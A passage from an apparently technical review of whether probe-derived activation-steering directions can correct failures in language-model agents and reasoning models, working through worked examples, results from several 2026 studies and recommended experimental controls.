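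The figures would then mean that 16 of 27 failures (59%) recovered. This is a high rate, but some of those robots might have recovered with a random vector or a simple restart. The researchers did test random vectors on a different outcome, how often the model reasoned. Random vectors left this at 1.6% to 3.0%, while the chosen vector raised it to between 20% and 100%, so the direction matters for that behaviour. A similar comparison for successful trips would show whether it also matters for reaching the destination.

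The effect of steering may also fade during a run. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) steered robot-control models using activations from successful and failed runs. The steered runs that succeeded stayed close to the usual activation path of successful runs. Those that failed either moved partway toward that path or returned to the path of failed runs. Because activations also reflect the robot's situation, this return could be a cause or a result of the failure.

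## Why a direction that predicts failure may not correct it

A probe can use any difference between failing and successful runs, even one that doesn't affect what the agent does next. Steering along the probe's direction helps only if it changes something that later layers use to choose an action. Four studies test whether such directions can correct errors, but only one steered an agent. The other three steered models that answer single medical, mathematical or coding questions, with no environment to act in.

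### A cause and a marker

Suppose two features of the activations differ between failing and successful runs. The first causes the error and is higher by 1 on average in failing runs. The second only marks hard tasks and is higher by 3. The direction from success to failure, scaled to length one, is

v = (1, 3) / √10 ≈ (0.32, 0.95)

A push of length 1 in the opposite direction lowers the cause by 0.32 and the marker by 0.95. Removing the full difference in the cause requires a push of √10, or about 3.2, which also lowers the marker by 3. This is harmless if later layers don't use the marker. But if the agent searches more carefully when the marker is high, the push makes it treat a hard task like an easy one.

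The probe with the highest AUROC may not give the best steering direction. Suppose that within each group, the two features follow independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that reads both features has an AUROC of 0.99. A probe that reads only the marker has an AUROC of 0.98, but steering along its direction would not change the cause. A probe that reads only the cause would give the best steering direction, but its AUROC is 0.76.

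A probe's weights also depend on how noisy each feature is. If the marker's standard deviation were 0.5, the best weights for prediction would be 1 on the cause for every 12 on the marker, and a push of length 1 in that direction would move the cause by only 0.08.

Comparing attempts at the same task would leave only the cause of failure in this example, but in real runs it would also leave features that respond to the consequences of an error, such as an error message. Lowering such a feature does not undo the command that produced the message.

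### Steering a web agent away from invented elements

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) steered the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct web agent that often invented page elements. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted these invented elements with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model began its reply.

The researchers turned the weights of trained probes into steering vectors that pointed toward valid actions. They tried three positions in the text, two layers at each position and five strengths. Steering worked best at layer 17, at the position where the model starts the part of its command that names the element. They then changed the list of actions from JSON to a numbered markdown list and applied the same vector. The table shows the share of invented elements that steering corrected and the share of valid actions that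 it broke.

| Strength | JSON list, corrected | JSON list, broken | Numbered list, corrected | Numbered list, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

At a strength of 80, steering with the JSON list corrected nothing and broke 96.9% of the valid actions.

At the rates in the table, steering every action with the best setting would reduce invalid actions from 326 to about 95 per 1,000. Those 95 include 47 actions that would have been valid without steering.

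An arbitrary disturbance is also unlikely to have this effect. Aghzal and colleagues tried dozens of other interventions that strengthened or weakened individual parts of the model, and the best corrected 8.9% of invented elements. But these interventions differed from steering in size and position, so they do not replace a test with random vectors. The study reports neither that test nor one with the steering vector's sign reversed.

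The new format also weakened the probe, so the direction seems to reflect both invented elements and the list's format. The percentages are consistent with 35 of 41 invented elements being corrected with the JSON list and 18 of 31 with the numbered list. Although these samples are small, the drop in the correction rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

A position where a probe works well may not be the best place to steer. Probes also detect a strong signal slightly later, when the model starts to write the element's name, but steering there corrected at most 46.3% of invented elements and, at that rate, broke at least 10.1% of valid actions.

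The study scored single actions, so we don't know whether steering helped the agent complete more tasks. A valid action can still be the wrong one, such as a click on an irrelevant link. The chance that steering breaks at least one valid action also grows with the length of the run. If steering had a 7% chance of breaking each valid action, independently of the others, it would have a 52% chance of breaking at least one in a run of ten.

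### Overthinking in medical questions

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports a more discouraging result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each of 10,178 medical exam questions ten times, reasoning step by step. If at least six of the ten answers to a question were correct, Liu labelled any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens "overthinking". More than 99% of wrong answers were that long, so the label in effect means a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right.

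A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, but always guessing "other error" would be 66.7% accurate. It found only 34% of the overthinking cases. Its balanced accuracy, which weights both kinds of error equally, was 62.3%, although the abstract uses that term for the 71.6%. A different probe, which separated overthinking from correct answers, reached 81.5%.

Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model on 1,273 test questions. All of them added a fixed vector to the residual stream.

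| Vector | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Average difference from correct answers, for the type of error that the activations most resembled | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| The part of that difference shared by all types of error | −12.1 |
| Probe weights, layer 16 | −3.0 to −0.4 |
| Weights of the probe for overthinking against correct answers, layers 14 and 17 | −3.8 to +1.5 |
| Average differences added at three or five layers at once | −1.6 to +0.2 |
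| Average differences measured at the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Directions built from one, three or five combined components | −6.2 to +1.8 |

The abstract describes all 29 effects as approximately zero, but seven of the settings lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and none raised it significantly. The 12.1-point loss came from a vector that pointed from wrong answers toward correct ones, which pushed every answer toward the average correct answer but made more of them wrong.

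Steering with the first vector in the table, at a strength of 1.5, corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers but made 17.4% of the correct ones wrong. These changes nearly cancelled out because the model was right more often than wrong without steering. Random sampling probably caused some of the changes, since accuracy without steering varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs.

Liu's explanation resembles the two-feature example. About 88% of the overthinking vector's squared length lies along the direction that all types of error share. A push of length 1 along the vector therefore moves the activation by only √0.12, or about 0.35, in the part specific to overthinking. This does not prove that the overlap is why steering failed, because the specific part may not be what causes overthinking.

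Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The direction therefore affects the answers. It may overlap with something the model needs for correct reasoning, or the model may need the direction itself. Liu acknowledges that he cannot tell which from the data.

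The results rule out large gains from these vectors but not small ones. For the first vector in the table, at a strength of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points, which includes a gain the size of the 1.1 points that Kaur and colleagues report. Liu also trained a small neural network to compute a different adjustment for each activation. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong. This single comparison needs repeating, but it suggests that the failure to improve accuracy may be specific to fixed vectors.

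### Removing an error signal in mathematics

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in the subtitle of *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which calls the error signal "diagnostic, not causal". They trained probes to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. For the two models they then tried to correct, the probes' AUROC on 200 new problems was about 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B.

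To steer, they reduced the part of the activation that lay along the probe's direction ŵ:

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

Setting α = 1 removes the component completely, and higher values reverse it. The 3-billion-parameter model gained at most 3 points, and it lost 6 at α = 8. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 4 points at α = 8. The paper doesn't report how many problems these figures are based on. If there were 200 problems and the results were independent, the standard error of a difference would be about 5 points, so the test could easily miss a useful gain.

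The steering method may also have been at fault. Setting a component to zero makes sense only if zero is typical of correct solutions. If the component averaged 10 in correct solutions and 12 in wrong ones, setting it to zero would move the activation far below both. The probe also learned its weights on rescaled activations, in which every entry has the same spread. Aghzal and colleagues converted such weights back to the original scale before steering, but the simplified code that Yuan and colleagues include does not. If the experiment used the same calculation as that code, it did not steer along the direction the probe used.

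They call their next test, activation patching, the strongest evidence against a causal role. They took activations from a correct solution and inserted them while the model was generating a new solution to the same problem. An equal mix of old and new activations reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero. But activations also represent the words the model has already written, and these differ between solutions, so mixing activations may ruin the output whether or not the error signal has a causal role. Patching activations from one correct solution into another would test this. If accuracy still fell to near zero, the original drop would not be evidence about the error signal.

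On the same problems, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, a gain the paper does not discuss. The percentages would fit a set of 15 problems, with five solved before and seven after, so the gain may well be due to chance. Even so, the result doesn't support the conclusion that the direction has no causal effect.

The study has better evidence that the signal carries little information about individual attempts. When Yuan and colleagues generated 12 solutions per problem and let the probe choose one, the smaller model's accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one solution was correct for 88% of the problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.95 across problems but was poor at choosing between solutions to the same problem, as one would expect if much of its score came from problem difficulty. If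 so, steering along that direction would mostly change a marker of difficulty.

### A positive result from 50 neurons

Steering can apparently raise accuracy on single-answer questions. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) improved Qwen3-1.7B on all ten of their mathematics and coding benchmarks by intervening on neurons. Neurons are the entries of a longer vector that each layer computes for a token before adding its update to the residual stream.

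The researchers first sampled correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and averaged each neuron's activation over the whole solution. They kept neurons whose average was positive for one outcome and negative for the other, then chose the 50 with the largest differences, about 0.03% of all neurons. While the model writes a new solution, the system shifts these neurons toward their values in correct solutions at every token, but only if a separate predictor has predicted failure from the activations produced by the prompt.

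Although the method selects neurons, it still adds a fixed vector to the residual stream whenever it is switched on. If a is the vector of neuron activations, s the chosen shift and W the matrix that turns neurons into the layer's update, then

W(a + αs) = Wa + αWs

and αWs is the same at every token. The important differences from Liu's method are therefore how the researchers choose the vectors and when they apply them. Liu took most vectors from the last token of each answer and usually steered every question. In a smaller test with 300 questions, Liu also steered only when a probe predicted an error, and found no significant gain. The models and questions differ too, so the studies don't show which change matters.

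The predictor probably helps by limiting the harm from steering. When the model is likely to fail a problem, there is seldom a correct answer for steering to spoil. Even a signal that only tracks difficulty is therefore useful for deciding when to intervene.

The largest gains come from very small tests. On two sets of competition problems, AIME-24 and AIME-25, accuracy rose by 13.0 and 13.6 points, or three more problems out of 23 and three out of 22. Across the eight benchmarks with no shared problems, steering raised the number solved by 52 out of 2,632, a gain of 2.0 points. (The other two benchmarks reuse coding problems from these eight with stricter tests.) Dong and colleagues also searched for the best steering strength but do not say which data they used, so some of the gain may come from how they chose the strength.

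As a control, shifting randomly chosen neurons reduced the number of solved problems from 11 to 8 on one AIME set and from 9 to 6 on the other. This makes it less likely that just any disturbance would have helped, although the samples are small.

Much of the gain from steering may depend on always choosing the most likely next token. When a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, generated text this way, steering raised its accuracy by 8.7 points on AIME-24 and 13.6 on AIME-25. With the random sampling its developer recommends, steering added only about 1.1 points on each test, or about one more correct answer over four runs. Random sampling had already raised the unsteered model's accuracy, so there were fewer errors left for steering to correct.

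### Controls for a causal claim

A higher success rate with steering is evidence that the intervention helped, but it does not show that the chosen direction was responsible. Four controls would make that case stronger:

- Random vectors of equal size, added at the same layers and tokens. Researchers should try several, because one may help or harm by luck. In a space of 4,096 entries, a random push of length 1 typically moves any given feature by only about 0.016, so random vectors may disturb the model less than a learned direction does. A stricter control would shuffle the success and failure labels, compute the average difference again and scale it to the same length.
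- The same vector with its sign reversed. If pushes in both directions free an agent from a loop, the disturbance matters more than the direction. Liu used this control for refusals of borderline requests. Pushing toward refusal raised the number of refusals from four to as many as nine out of 50, while the opposite push left it between three and five. There was little room for it to fall, so a fair test needs a baseline that can move both ways.
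- A changed format, with the tasks kept the same. The web agent's vector lost about a third of its effect in this test. In Dong and colleagues' study, removing the phrase "Let's think step by step" from the prompt left a gain of three problems on AIME-24 but none on AIME-25.
- Harm to runs that were going well, counted separately from the failures that steering corrects. The break-even formula of Vasudev and colleagues applies here too. With 85.4% of errors corrected and 7.0% of valid actions broken, steering reduces the number of invalid actions only if the agent gets more than 7.6% of them wrong without it. With the numbered list, the threshold is 10.8%.

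For an agent, these comparisons require complete runs, because changing one action changes the steps that follow. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the agent's chosen action from the list, the agent chose the same element at the next step as in the original run in only 28.1% of cases, so a step-by-step comparison would soon involve different pages. Detecting a rise in task success from 60% to 70% with 80% probability would take about 350 independent runs per condition. Comparing four conditions (no steering, the chosen vector, random vectors and the reversed sign) would take about 1,400 runs.
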